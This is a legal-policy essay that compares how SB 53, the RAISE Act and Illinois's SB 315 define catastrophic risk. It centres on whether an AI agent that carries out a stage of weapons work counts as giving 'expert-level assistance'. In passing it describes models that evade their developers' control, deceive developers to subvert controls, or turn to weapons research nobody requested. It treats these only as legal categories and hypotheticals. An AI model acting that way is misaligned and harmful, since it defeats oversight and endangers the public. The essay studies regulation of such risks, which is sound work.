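# How California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover AI agents that work on weapons

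## What the two laws say and why the category matters

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) are state laws on the safety of the most powerful AI models. Both mainly require the companies that train these models to publish how they handle the gravest risks and to report serious incidents to the state. California's governor approved SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025), and it has been in force since 1 January 2026. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Most of the duties in both laws depend on the term "catastrophic risk", which the two legislatures defined in the same words.

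Suppose a man who wants to build a biological weapon gives one part of the project to an AI agent, meaning a model connected to tools and set to pursue a goal over many steps. The agent works on it overnight and gives him the finished result. Which part of the definition covers this?

Three categories might cover the man's agent. The assistance category is for a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. The autonomous-conduct category is for a model that commits a cyberattack or one of a few listed crimes with no meaningful human oversight. The control category is for a model that evades the control of its developer or user. The man's agent did not evade anyone's control. It worked with nobody watching, but building a weapon is not a cyberattack and is not named among the listed crimes. It did help him, though by doing the work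 rather than explaining how to do it. The assistance category is therefore the obvious answer, but how certain that answer is depends on the wording.

### Who has duties

Both laws place their duties on a "frontier developer", a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training takes more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Counting those later stages matters for agents because that is when developers do much of the work of turning a model into a competent agent. Neither law puts a duty on the person who uses an agent to work on weapons, or on a company that only builds an agent from someone else's model.

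The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York's act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts accredited New York colleges and universities doing academic research. SB 53 has neither limit. The law firm Morrison Foerster infers in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* that the California law may reach developers based elsewhere.

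### The definition, piece by piece

The enacted California text, reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), and the codified New York text, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), define "catastrophic risk" with the same structure. Each describes a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer will "materially contribute" to harm above a certain size by developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model is doing one of the three listed things.

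A "foreseeable and material risk" can exist before anyone has died, so a developer has to consider a case like the man and his agent before it happens. Neither act defines "foreseeable" or "material" or attaches a probability to them. It would still be hard for a developer to argue that weapons use was unforeseeable, because the California legislature's findings mention "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control". These three risks roughly match the three categories. New York's legislature copied many of California's findings but left that list out.

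"Materially contribute" requires a weaker link than "cause". Even if the man does most of the project himself, buys in the rest and uses the agent for only one stage, the model can still have contributed materially to what follows. The acts do not define how large the contribution must be. An agent that completed a stage the man could not have managed would surely qualify, while one that only tidied his spreadsheets would not. Cases in between are open to a good deal of argument, and no court has yet had to settle the question.

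To meet the size threshold, an incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. An attack that killed nobody but put 51 people in intensive care would be large enough. (The synopsis in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on the bill, shortens this to "more than 50 deaths", which is too narrow.) Property may be tangible or intangible, but a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count. Some law-firm summaries still give New York's threshold as 100 people, a figure from the first version of the RAISE Act, which the legislature has since replaced. The current wording is "more than fifty", as shown in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*, which was checked against the official text on 14 November 2026.

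All of that harm has to arise from "a single incident", a phrase that neither act defines. The phrase is easy to apply to a weapon, because one release is one incident however many months of work went into it. It is harder to apply to agents that run in many copies. If an agent stole $10 million from each of 200 firms in a week, the total would be $2 billion, but a developer could argue that these were 200 incidents, each far below the threshold. Treating the whole campaign as one incident seems at least as natural, and neither act settles the question.

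In each category, the model is the one acting. The assistance category covers "expert-level assistance in the creation or release of" a CBRN weapon. It applies whether or not a human supervised the model, and it does not specify who receives the help. The autonomous-conduct category requires both that there be "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and that the conduct be either a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. The control category is the shortest and does not mention specific crimes or weapons. A model that evades the control of its developer or user satisfies it whatever the model does next, provided that harm on the required scale could follow.

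Wiley's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), misstates that last category by adding the condition that the evasion happen "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The statute attaches that condition to a different provision, on models that deceive their developers, and not to the control category.

Three exclusions apply to the whole definition. The public-information exclusion matters most for weapons work. It removes any risk from information in a model's output if a textbook, journal, website or other source already makes that information "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form". The other source cannot itself be a foundation model. A developer therefore cannot qualify for the exclusion by showing that a rival's chatbot would have given the same answer. Small free models do not count as public sources either,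 because the definition of "foundation model" has no computing threshold. The exclusion concerns information, and it is much less clear whether it can apply to work that an agent performs.

A second exclusion covers "lawful activity of the federal government", so a federal weapons laboratory that lawfully used an agent would create no catastrophic risk in the legal sense, however dangerous the work. Foreign governments have no such exclusion. The remaining exclusion covers harm that a model causes "in combination with other software", but only if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This does little to exempt agents, even though every agent is a model combined with other software. The definition already leaves out models that did not materially contribute, and a model that chose the steps and called the tools did contribute.

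Legislators added the public-information and federal exclusions to the California bill late. According to the committee analysis, these were among several changes that narrowed the bill to answer its opponents. Legislators also merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk", which is partly why so much now depends on that one term.

### The Illinois copy

A third state has since adopted the definition. Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, as Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) reports, and it too takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk word for word, including the categories and the exclusions. The differences are typographical, in that Illinois writes the billion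 dollars in figures only and joins the items of each list with "or".

The neighbouring definitions differ slightly more. In California and New York, a developer that gives a model to outsiders mainly for "developing or evaluating" it has not deployed it, and Illinois adds "researching" to those purposes. The two older acts also count the computing power that a developer "has used, or intends to use", while Illinois leaves out intended use. Neither difference affects the categories, so any gap in the definition exists in all three states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three acts together as a "de facto national compliance standard".

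Illinois goes further in one respect by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Its framework duty also starts in 2028, and its deadline for reporting incidents is 72 hours, as in New York.

### What depends on the definition

The table sets out the main duties that SB 53 and the RAISE Act share, and how far each one turns on the definition.

| Duty | Who owes it | What turns on "catastrophic risk" |
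|---|---|---|
| Write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | Nearly all of it: thresholds, mitigations, outside assessment, internal use |
| Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers | Only the risk summaries, which large developers must add |
| Send the state summaries of risk assessments for internal use, normally every three months | Large frontier developers | All of it |
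| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Two of the four kinds of incident |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement | All frontier developers on risk; large ones also on their frameworks | The whole ban on statements about risk and its management |

The main requirement in both laws is a frontier AI framework, in which a large developer describes, among other things, the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", what it does when a model crosses one, and how it manages risk from models that it runs only inside the company. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. The two laws require almost identical frameworks (Morrison Foerster calls them identical), but the wording differs. SB 53 requires the developer to describe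 how it "approaches" each topic, whereas the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that replaced the first version of the RAISE Act, requires a description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" it. A New York regulator could argue that this wording requires a more specific description.

The transparency report discloses less than its name suggests. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold must list its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. None of this covers weapons unless a restriction mentions them. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. All developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security,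 and weapons assessments will probably be heavily redacted.

The two states set different deadlines for reporting incidents. California requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. New York requires a report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, both states give the developer 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

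The ban on misleading statements has an exception for statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances.

Penalties are modest for companies of this size. California's attorney general can recover up to $1 million per violation, down from $10 million before the amendments listed in the committee analysis. New York's attorney general can recover up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. These penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that did not report an incident would break the law in either state but face no penalty under either act.

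Neither law bans a model or sets a level of risk above which a developer must stop. According to the committee analysis, California's bill "does not prescribe any particular standards". A large developer could publish a framework stating that it will release a model capable of doing the man's work for him, follow that framework and still comply. New York comes closest to a prohibition by barring large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, but the statement covers owners, addresses and contacts and contains nothing about safety. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that the state began taking registrations on 10 November 2026. A week later, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), Attorney General Letitia James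 announced a unit to enforce the act.

The victims of an attack could not sue under either act. New York's expressly rules out a private right of action, and in California only the attorney general can sue for penalties. Both acts leave existing remedies in place, so victims could still bring an ordinary negligence claim. California makes one exception, for employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can sue a frontier developer that retaliates against them for reporting a danger. For these employees, SB 53 adds a second definition of catastrophic risk to the Labor Code, which replaces "frontier model" with "foundation model". A covered engineer who reports a danger from one of the developer's smaller models is therefore protected, even though the developer does not have to report on that model to the state.

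### Overlaps are cheap and gaps are not

The words "any of the following" introduce the three categories, so a risk that fits any one of them is a catastrophic risk. If the man's agent falls under both the assistance category and the autonomous-conduct category, the developer has the same duties as it would under either one alone. Deciding which of the two fits better therefore doesn't change what the developer must do.

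A gap in the categories would arise if a court held that "assistance" means advice, so that an agent which carries out a step has not assisted anyone, and also held that making a weapon is none of the listed crimes. The man's agent would then fit no category, and the risk of such agents would drop out of everything in the right-hand column of the table. The developer would need no threshold, mitigation or summary for that risk, and could even mislead the public about it without breaching the rule on statements about catastrophic risk. Some incident reports would still be required, because both laws require a report when loss of control of a model causes death or injury, whatever the category. That requirement wouldn't apply to the man's agent, because nobody lost control of it. In California a developer would probably lose this argument, since courts there must construe the act liberally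 to serve its purposes. The possibility is still worth taking seriously, because the text doesn't define "assistance".

Whether a gap exists depends on how much the agent does and how closely a human follows it. Four situations are enough to sort the cases:

- An adviser is a model that only answers, so that the man does everything himself.
- A supervised agent acts, while its human user directs or checks its steps.
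- An unsupervised agent has been given a task by a human and left alone with it.
- A self-directed agent does something that no human asked for.

The acts use none of these names, and the same agent can move from one situation to another in an afternoon. The man's agent was unsupervised. If he had approved each step, it would have been a supervised agent doing the same work with the same result. The autonomous-conduct category then could not have applied, and the assistance category would have fit no better or worse than before.

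The category can affect how a developer tests its models even where it makes no legal difference. Both acts leave each large developer to define its own thresholds, and the developer needs tests to tell whether a model has reached them. To test for assistance, a developer might ask a model hard biology questions and have experts grade the answers, while to test for autonomous conduct it might see whether an agent can break into a simulated computer network. Both tests are sensible, but a developer could run them every quarter without checking whether its agent can carry out a stage of a weapons project alone. The category also matters after an incident, because both states require a report of a critical safety incident to include the reasons it qualifies as one. If it qualifies because of harm from a catastrophic risk, those reasons must include which of the three categories covers what the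 model did.

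## New York's first definition and what its replacement removed

The possible gap for the man's agent comes from the word "assistance", which was not in the definition that New York's legislature passed in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed this first version of the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, but the legislature replaced it before it took effect, so no developer ever had to comply with it. It is still useful for comparison because it covered the same dangers in different words, under which it hardly mattered whether a model had advised or acted.

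### A weapons branch that named the result

The central term in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) was "critical harm". It meant the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property, "caused or materially enabled by" a large developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model. The harm had to result from either "the creation or use" of a CBRN weapon or an AI model acting "with no meaningful human intervention" in a way that would be a crime under the state's penal law if a human did it. The crime had to be one that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Soliciting or aiding and abetting such a crime also counted.

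The weapons branch specified a result but not what the model had to do to bring it about. The man might have used the model as an adviser and done all the work himself, checked each step an agent took, or left the agent alone overnight. If a weapon resulted, the remaining question in each case was whether the model had caused or materially enabled the harm. The branch would have covered even a self-directed agent that made a weapon nobody had asked for.

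The first definition also did not require the model's help to be "expert-level". Suppose the man is a trained biologist who lacks only time, and he finishes because an agent does the routine work for him. A junior assistant could have done that work, but the agent's help may still have materially enabled the harm. The current wording would probably exclude this case. But "materially enabled" seems somewhat stricter than the current "materially contribute", since something can contribute to a harm without making it possible.

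The autonomous branch would also have covered the overnight agent, because a human assistant who knowingly did the same work would be aiding and abetting whatever crime the man was committing. The reference to solicitation would have mattered if an agent, without human direction, paid a stranger to carry out a step it could not do. The model that acted did not have to be a frontier model, as long as the developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model had enabled the harm.

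### The human in between

Nearly every weapons case involves a human who releases the weapon. Under the first version, harm inflicted by such an "intervening human actor" counted as the result of a developer's activities only if the activities were a "substantial factor" in the harm, the person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of the activities, and better design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the harm.

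The man's agent would meet the first condition if it completed a stage he could not have managed himself. Whether the third condition was met would depend on the developer's safeguards. It would be met if ordinary monitoring would have flagged a night of weapons work, but a developer that had already done everything reasonable could say the harm fell outside the definition.

Under the second condition, a developer could have argued that a mass-casualty attack is never a *probable* consequence of releasing a general-purpose model, even though it is foreseeable that someone among many millions of users will try to build a weapon. Taken literally, this argument would have excluded almost everything from the weapons branch, so a court would surely have resisted it. It was still a serious defence, and the developer could have raised it whether the model had advised the man or done the work for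 him. Only a self-directed agent that also released the weapon would have fallen outside the rule entirely, because no human would have acted between the model and the harm.

The current act sets no such conditions. Like the first version, it lets a developer assert that another person is responsible for a harm. The developer can therefore blame the man, but doing so does not remove the risk he poses from the definition.

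### Reports before anyone was hurt

The earlier version of the RAISE Act was also stricter. It barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. A developer that found its agent could complete a stage of a weapons project would have had to consider whether it could lawfully release the agent.

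The developer would also have had to report a "safety incident" within 72 hours. The term covered critical harm itself and four kinds of event that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk" of it. One kind was a frontier model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". If a drug company set an agent to work on an ordinary project and the agent turned to weapons research nobody had asked for, the model's developer would have had to tell the state, even if an engineer noticed and stopped the agent before anyone was hurt.

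The man's agent did what he requested, so his case would not count as a model acting without a user's request. It might fit two other kinds of incident in the definition, neither of which required a casualty. It could be "unauthorized use of a frontier model" if the developer's terms forbade weapons work, or the critical failure of a technical control if a safeguard should have stopped him.

### The Californian ancestor

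Much of New York's wording came from SB 1047, an earlier bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, who went on to write SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. Its final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), also used the term "critical harm". One part of the definition covered the "creation or use" of a CBRN weapon "in a manner that results in mass casualties". Another covered a model that "acts with limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision", causes death, great bodily injury or loss of property, and does what would be a Penal Code crime "that requires intent, recklessness, or gross negligence", or complicity in one.

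New York's drafters kept this structure but tightened the test of autonomy from "limited" to "no meaningful" human intervention. They left out SB 1047's catch-all for "other grave harms" of similar severity and its exclusion for information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere. They added the three conditions on intervening humans to SB 1047's definition. They took the four kinds of safety incident from SB 1047 almost unchanged.

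SB 1047 also had a separate branch for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, which applied whether the model carried out the attack itself or gave someone "precise instructions" for it. The drafters did not need to name both cases in the weapons branch, because it already covered any route to the result.

The crimes covered also changed during that bill's passage. In June 2024, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the autonomous branch covered only a "serious or violent felony". The test was whether the conduct would be a felony if done "by a human with the requisite mental state", so nobody would have had to show that the model itself had a guilty mind. The later texts leave this point to inference.

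### How "expert-level assistance" got in

SB 53 started out close to SB 1047, but added a model evading control to the harms it covered. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the text of 27 March 2025, which defined a "critical risk" as one of harm through the "creation and release" of a CBRN weapon, a cyberattack, a model committing any Penal Code violation with a mental element "with limited human intervention", or a model evading control. The bill then contained only whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster, so the definition mainly determined which employee warnings the law would protect.

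The phrase "expert-level assistance" was in SB 53 by 8 July 2025, the date of the bill text described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) also records an amendment on 23 May, but the phrase was more likely added in July. On 9 July Encode AI (2025), an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, welcomed newly announced amendments expanding the bill. The July text required developers to publish how they test for catastrophic risk, and it replaced the list of results with a list of "dangerous capabilities", meaning things a model can do.

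This may explain the change of approach, since a developer can test whether a model gives expert-level help but not whether somebody will make a weapon. But nobody involved seems to have given that reason publicly. Encode AI attributed the amendments to the recommendations of an expert group that Newsom had convened after his veto. Supporters listed those recommendations in a letter reproduced in the California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an Assembly floor analysis. They concern transparency, incident reports and whistleblowers, and do not specify how to define a weapons risk.

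The examples before the legislators may have had some influence. The July analysis illustrates biological risk with a classroom exercise at MIT in which students questioned chatbots, and "assistance" describes that well. Its chemical example is closer to an agent, because a modified drug-design system generated the candidate compounds itself. The analysis also mentions tests of agents on scientific research and cyberattacks.

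Developers could use one line of the July text to argue, though weakly, for reading "assistance" narrowly. A model had a dangerous capability if it could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", while for weapons the text mentioned only assistance. A lawyer could say that the drafters knew the difference between doing and assisting and chose only assisting for weapons. But nobody "conducts" a weapon, and assistance in creating one can easily include doing some of the creating. Wiener's own example at a hearing on 11 September also supports a broader reading. Asked for the worst scenarios, he began with "models that want to create nuclear, chemical, biological, radiological weapons", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). A court would probably give little weight to such an offhand answer.

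The July text also covered harm arising from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The enacted text keeps only "a single incident", which would help a developer argue that an agent's many thefts were separate incidents.

### The short list of crimes

By July, SB 53 no longer covered complicity, and its listed crimes were extortion, theft and any "serious or violent felony". By 5 September, murder and assault had replaced the felony phrase, and assisting in a cyberattack no longer counted. The bill had also changed "limited human intervention" to "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". LegiScan shows amendments on 17 July, 2 September and 5 September, so the final list dates from one of those. California's drafters may have borrowed the phrase "no meaningful human intervention" from the bill New York's legislature passed in June. Most of these changes narrowed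 SB 53, but lowering the casualty threshold from 100 people to 50, which had happened by 2 September, broadened it.

No one has explained the choice of crimes. In September the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed "narrowing and refining various definitions" among the changes made to meet opponents' concerns. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, had called the definition "vague and overreaching". A list of named crimes is at least more definite than a class of felonies, but the group's example of an abstract risk, evasion of control, stayed in the definition. Adam Billen of Encode AI told the September hearing that the last amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and other stakeholders. Six days later Wiener told the San Francisco Public Press that he could not recall many of the details.

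The causal test may be looser partly because SB 53, unlike SB 1047, did not make developers liable for harm. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* stresses this difference. An industry can more easily accept "materially contribute" as a standard when it triggers a duty to publish than when it could lead to damages.

### What New York exchanged

On 8 January 2026 the first version's sponsors, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, introduced amendments that replaced its whole text with one largely copied from SB 53. The table compares the two New York definitions.

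| Point | First version | Replacement | Effect for an agent on a weapons task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion, from a single incident | Wider for casualties, because smaller attacks count |
| Weapons branch | Creation or use of a CBRN weapon | Expert-level assistance in creating or releasing one | Narrower, because the model's own work must qualify |
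| Degree of autonomy | No meaningful human intervention | No meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision | Narrower, because watching may be enough to exclude the agent |
| Crimes | Any penal-law crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Murder, assault, extortion and theft, with cyberattacks listed separately | Narrower, because making a weapon is not on the list |
| Complicity | Soliciting, or aiding and abetting, such a crime | No mention | Narrower, because helping a human criminal is no longer enough in itself |
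| Intervening actor | Harm counts only if three conditions hold | No such conditions | Wider, because the developer loses a defence |

The change in the autonomy row would matter if the man had watched the agent's log all night without typing anything. He would not have intervened, but he might well have supervised. The old autonomous branch could still have applied to that agent, but the new one probably could not, which would leave only the assistance category.

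The replacement also made some changes that the table does not show. It made evasion of control a category of its own, whereas the first version only required developers to test for it. It added the public-information exclusion, which mainly helps developers of advisers. It also dropped a rule under which a smaller model trained on a frontier model's output could itself count as a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million, so a cheap but capable agent made this way may now fall outside the act.

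If "assistance" includes carrying out a task, the new definition may cover more weapons cases than the old one, because it sets a lower threshold and drops the rule on intervening humans. But the replacement also removed the ban on deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk, along with most reporting before harm. Under the New York State Senate's replacement, three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. If the drug company's agent were caught before it caused harm, the incident would be reportable only if the agent had deceived its developer in this way.

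### The reasons given

Hochul asked in her signing memo for "certain clarifications" about the dangers that companies would have to report, according to the San Francisco Public Press, whose account is critical of the whole change. She had signed on the understanding that the legislature would amend the act quickly. In the replacement's findings, the legislature gave a more general justification, that the public and the government need standardised disclosures and timely reports. It did not explain there why it removed the old definition.

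Gounardes said Hochul's office had insisted on California's approach to reporting. "We could not get them to see our point of view on that," he told the paper. His office had wanted companies to report stolen model weights before anyone was hurt. This matters for weapons because a thief can run a stolen model without the developer's monitoring. Gounardes called the outcome a pragmatic compromise and said he was "happy where we ended", but hoped to reopen the question later. The original act would have taken effect if the amendments had failed, but his spokesman said before the vote that missing the March deadline would mean the legislature was not doing its job.

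He also described "a lot of pressure from the VC [venture capital] community". Leading the Future, a political fund, gave money to Hochul's re-election campaign and worked against Bores, who was running for Congress. The fund had more than $100 million from the firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. Supporters of the act also raised money for Hochul, including nearly $250,000 at a dinner Bores co-hosted with AI experts and engineers. None of this proves what changed the text. The public argument was about early reporting, penalties and which companies to cover, and the new weapons wording seems to have come from California's law along with the rest of the replacement text.

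## Agents that do laboratory work: is acting a form of assistance?

Both current laws cover a model "providing expert-level assistance" with a weapon, and neither defines the phrase. The man's agent worked overnight and gave him the result, so it falls in the assistance category only if doing work counts as assisting and the work was skilled enough. Real agents have already done comparable work on harmless biology, and those projects show what such an agent contributes and how much humans still do.

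### What laboratory agents have done

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected the language model GPT-5 to a laboratory in Boston where robots run the experiments. They wanted to cut the cost of making proteins without living cells, a common research technique. GPT-5 designed a batch of mixtures, the robots prepared and measured them, and software returned the results to GPT-5, which interpreted them and designed the next batch. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues) reports that after six rounds over six months, the cost was $422 per gram, 40% below the previous record of $698. The paper counts 29,527 different mixtures, while OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), gives a total of more than 36,000.

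Ginkgo's staff prepared the materials and loaded and unloaded the machines, but they also made decisions that affected the result. When early measurements were too noisy, they changed how they prepared some ingredients. They improved two of the main inputs halfway through and bought extra ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested. Before the fourth round, they gave the model internet access and another group's paper describing the record it had to beat. Smith and colleagues attribute the jump in performance that followed to the new tools and the better inputs together.

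OpenAI had divided the work differently in an earlier project with the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio. According to OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), GPT-5 proposed changes to a standard way of copying DNA, and human scientists carried them out and uploaded the data. They gave it no guidance apart from clarifying questions. The final method produced 79 times as many correct copies from the same amount of DNA. Although GPT-5 was only an adviser, it chose the direction of the research.

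In a small trial in the same project, a robot carried out one of the improved procedures, with a language model turning written English into the robot's actions. The improvement over the standard method was nearly as large as when people did the work (2.13-fold against 2.39-fold), but the robot's absolute yields were about ten times lower.

Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden combined language models with automated reasoning and a laboratory robot to study brewer's yeast. Wik (2026) reports in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* that the system identified questions, recommended experiments and evaluated the outcomes. The researchers expect AI to take over more of "the routine cycles of hypothesis generation and experimental testing", while humans set priorities and provide ethical oversight.

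A study from the research institute RAND, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), came closer to weapons. It tested agents built on seven models with the specialised software that biologists use for design and prediction. Many scored about 80% on questions about which tool performs a given function, but all did worse when the question described a realistic project. In two case studies the agents could operate such tools, but most could not do so consistently. They often failed because they mishandled data or made mistakes when working unattended, and giving them more biological detail did not reliably help. Models with private weights also refused many of the riskier requests, or filters blocked those requests. Even so, Lee and colleagues concluded that agents could help people without the usual expertise use these tools.

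### Doing the work as a way of assisting

No court appears to have ruled on what "assistance" means in either act. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and the RAISE Act has not yet taken effect, so arguments about the word rely on its ordinary meaning, the rest of the definition and legislative records.

Suppose the man has a set-up like Ginkgo's and uses it for one stage of his project. He reads the results each evening and approves the next batch, which makes his agent a supervised agent. (How little he could do before the law stopped calling this supervision is a separate question, and the assistance category applies either way.)

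In ordinary English, people assist one another by doing things at least as often as by explaining them. Laboratory assistants, for example, prepare samples and run instruments. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of agents that act in digital and physical settings, covers a microscopy system called Artificially Intelligent Lab Assistant.

Other parts of the definition give this reading only limited support. The assistance category covers help with the "release" of a weapon, which is an act, but someone can help with an act by giving advice, so the word gives little indication of what form the help must take. Both laws also define an AI model as a system whose outputs "can influence physical or virtual environments", according to the text that AGORA reproduces for California and the New York State Senate's replacement bill. That description fits agents well, but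 it closely follows a definition of AI systems that the OECD wrote for general use, and there is no sign that anyone chose it with weapons in mind.

The legislature's papers are somewhat more useful. In September 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave an example of an incident that developers would have to report to the police: "the detection that their model helped develop a bioweapon". Doing part of the development is surely a form of help. The committee had already warned in its July analysis that a frontier model "could help cure disease or design the next pandemic", though this could mean either that the model does the designing or that it only helps.

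Federal law uses a similar phrase. It is a crime to give "material support or resources" for terrorism, which the statute, as published on GovInfo, says includes "expert advice or assistance". The statute defines that phrase as "advice or assistance derived from scientific, technical or other specialized knowledge". If "assistance" meant only advice, the word would add nothing. The statute also lists "training" separately, and the U.S. Department of Justice notes in its Supreme Court petition in *United States v. Humanitarian Law Project* that Congress defined "training" and "expert advice or assistance" separately in 2004. So "assistance" in federal law seems to mean something other than giving advice or teaching a skill, most obviously doing expert work.

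A developer's lawyer could reply that the federal list also includes "service" and "personnel", and that work for somebody else belongs under those entries. That is a fair point about the federal statute, but it does not apply well to SB 53. Congress wrote a long list whose entries often overlap, whereas the drafters of SB 53 used the single word "assistance", which has to cover whatever help they were worried about. The federal definition is also only an analogy, because it does not bind a state court interpreting a state law.

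There are four main arguments for a narrow reading:

- Assistance needs a recipient. An agent that does the whole job has replaced the man, and he is more like its customer.
- The public-information exclusion concerns "information that a frontier model outputs". Legislators would hardly have needed it unless they were thinking of models that answer questions.
- The September analysis illustrates the weapons risk with a model that can "guide a user", which describes an adviser.
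- The autonomous-conduct category begins with the words "engaging in conduct". When the drafters wanted to cover acts, they evidently knew how to write it.

These arguments are not very persuasive when the agent is supervised. The man is there every evening, so someone receives the help. The exclusion and the committee's example show that assistance includes answers, which nobody disputes, but not that it is limited to them.

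The contrast with "engaging in conduct" is the best of these arguments, but it leads to a result that probably no legislature wanted. The autonomous-conduct category applies only where there is no meaningful human oversight. If a model's acts could fall only into that category, a supervised agent's work on a weapon would fall outside both categories. A model would then create a catastrophic risk by explaining a step to the man, but not by carrying out the same step under his supervision.

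The laboratory projects add a practical objection to reading "assistance" as advice alone. GPT-5 gave OpenAI's two partners much the same thing, a written description of what to try next. At Red Queen Bio a scientist read it and did the work, while at Ginkgo software converted it into instructions for robots. Under the narrow reading, the same kind of output would be assistance in the first laboratory but not in the second. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, describes a similar shift in biological software. GPT-4 could give step-by-step instructions for using a design tool, and newer agents can increasingly carry out some of the design work themselves. Under the narrow reading, the risk would no longer count as assistance once the user did not have to follow the instructions.

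The broad reading is therefore clearly stronger for a supervised agent. It is a little weaker if the man goes to bed and leaves the agent alone, because we would not normally say that a builder "assisted" a householder who was at the office all day. But the acts require assistance "in the creation or release of" a weapon and do not mention assistance to anyone. An agent that completed one stage overnight has assisted in the creation of the weapon, even if the man was asleep. The case is harder if nobody asked the agent to do anything, because there is no one it could be helping.

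### What makes help expert-level

"Expert-level" could describe the knowledge behind the help, the quality of the help, or the person the man would otherwise have had to recruit. Help that is expert-level in one of these senses is usually, but not always, expert-level in the others.

The September analysis supports a test based on the model's knowledge, since the committee wrote that each category covers a capability that would once have "required expert-level knowledge". But current models would nearly always pass such a test. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute found that models outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing protocols and troubleshooting laboratory work. If a model's knowledge were enough, everything it did would be expert-level, including tidying the man's spreadsheets. The federal definition avoids this problem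 because it requires the assistance itself to derive from the specialised knowledge.

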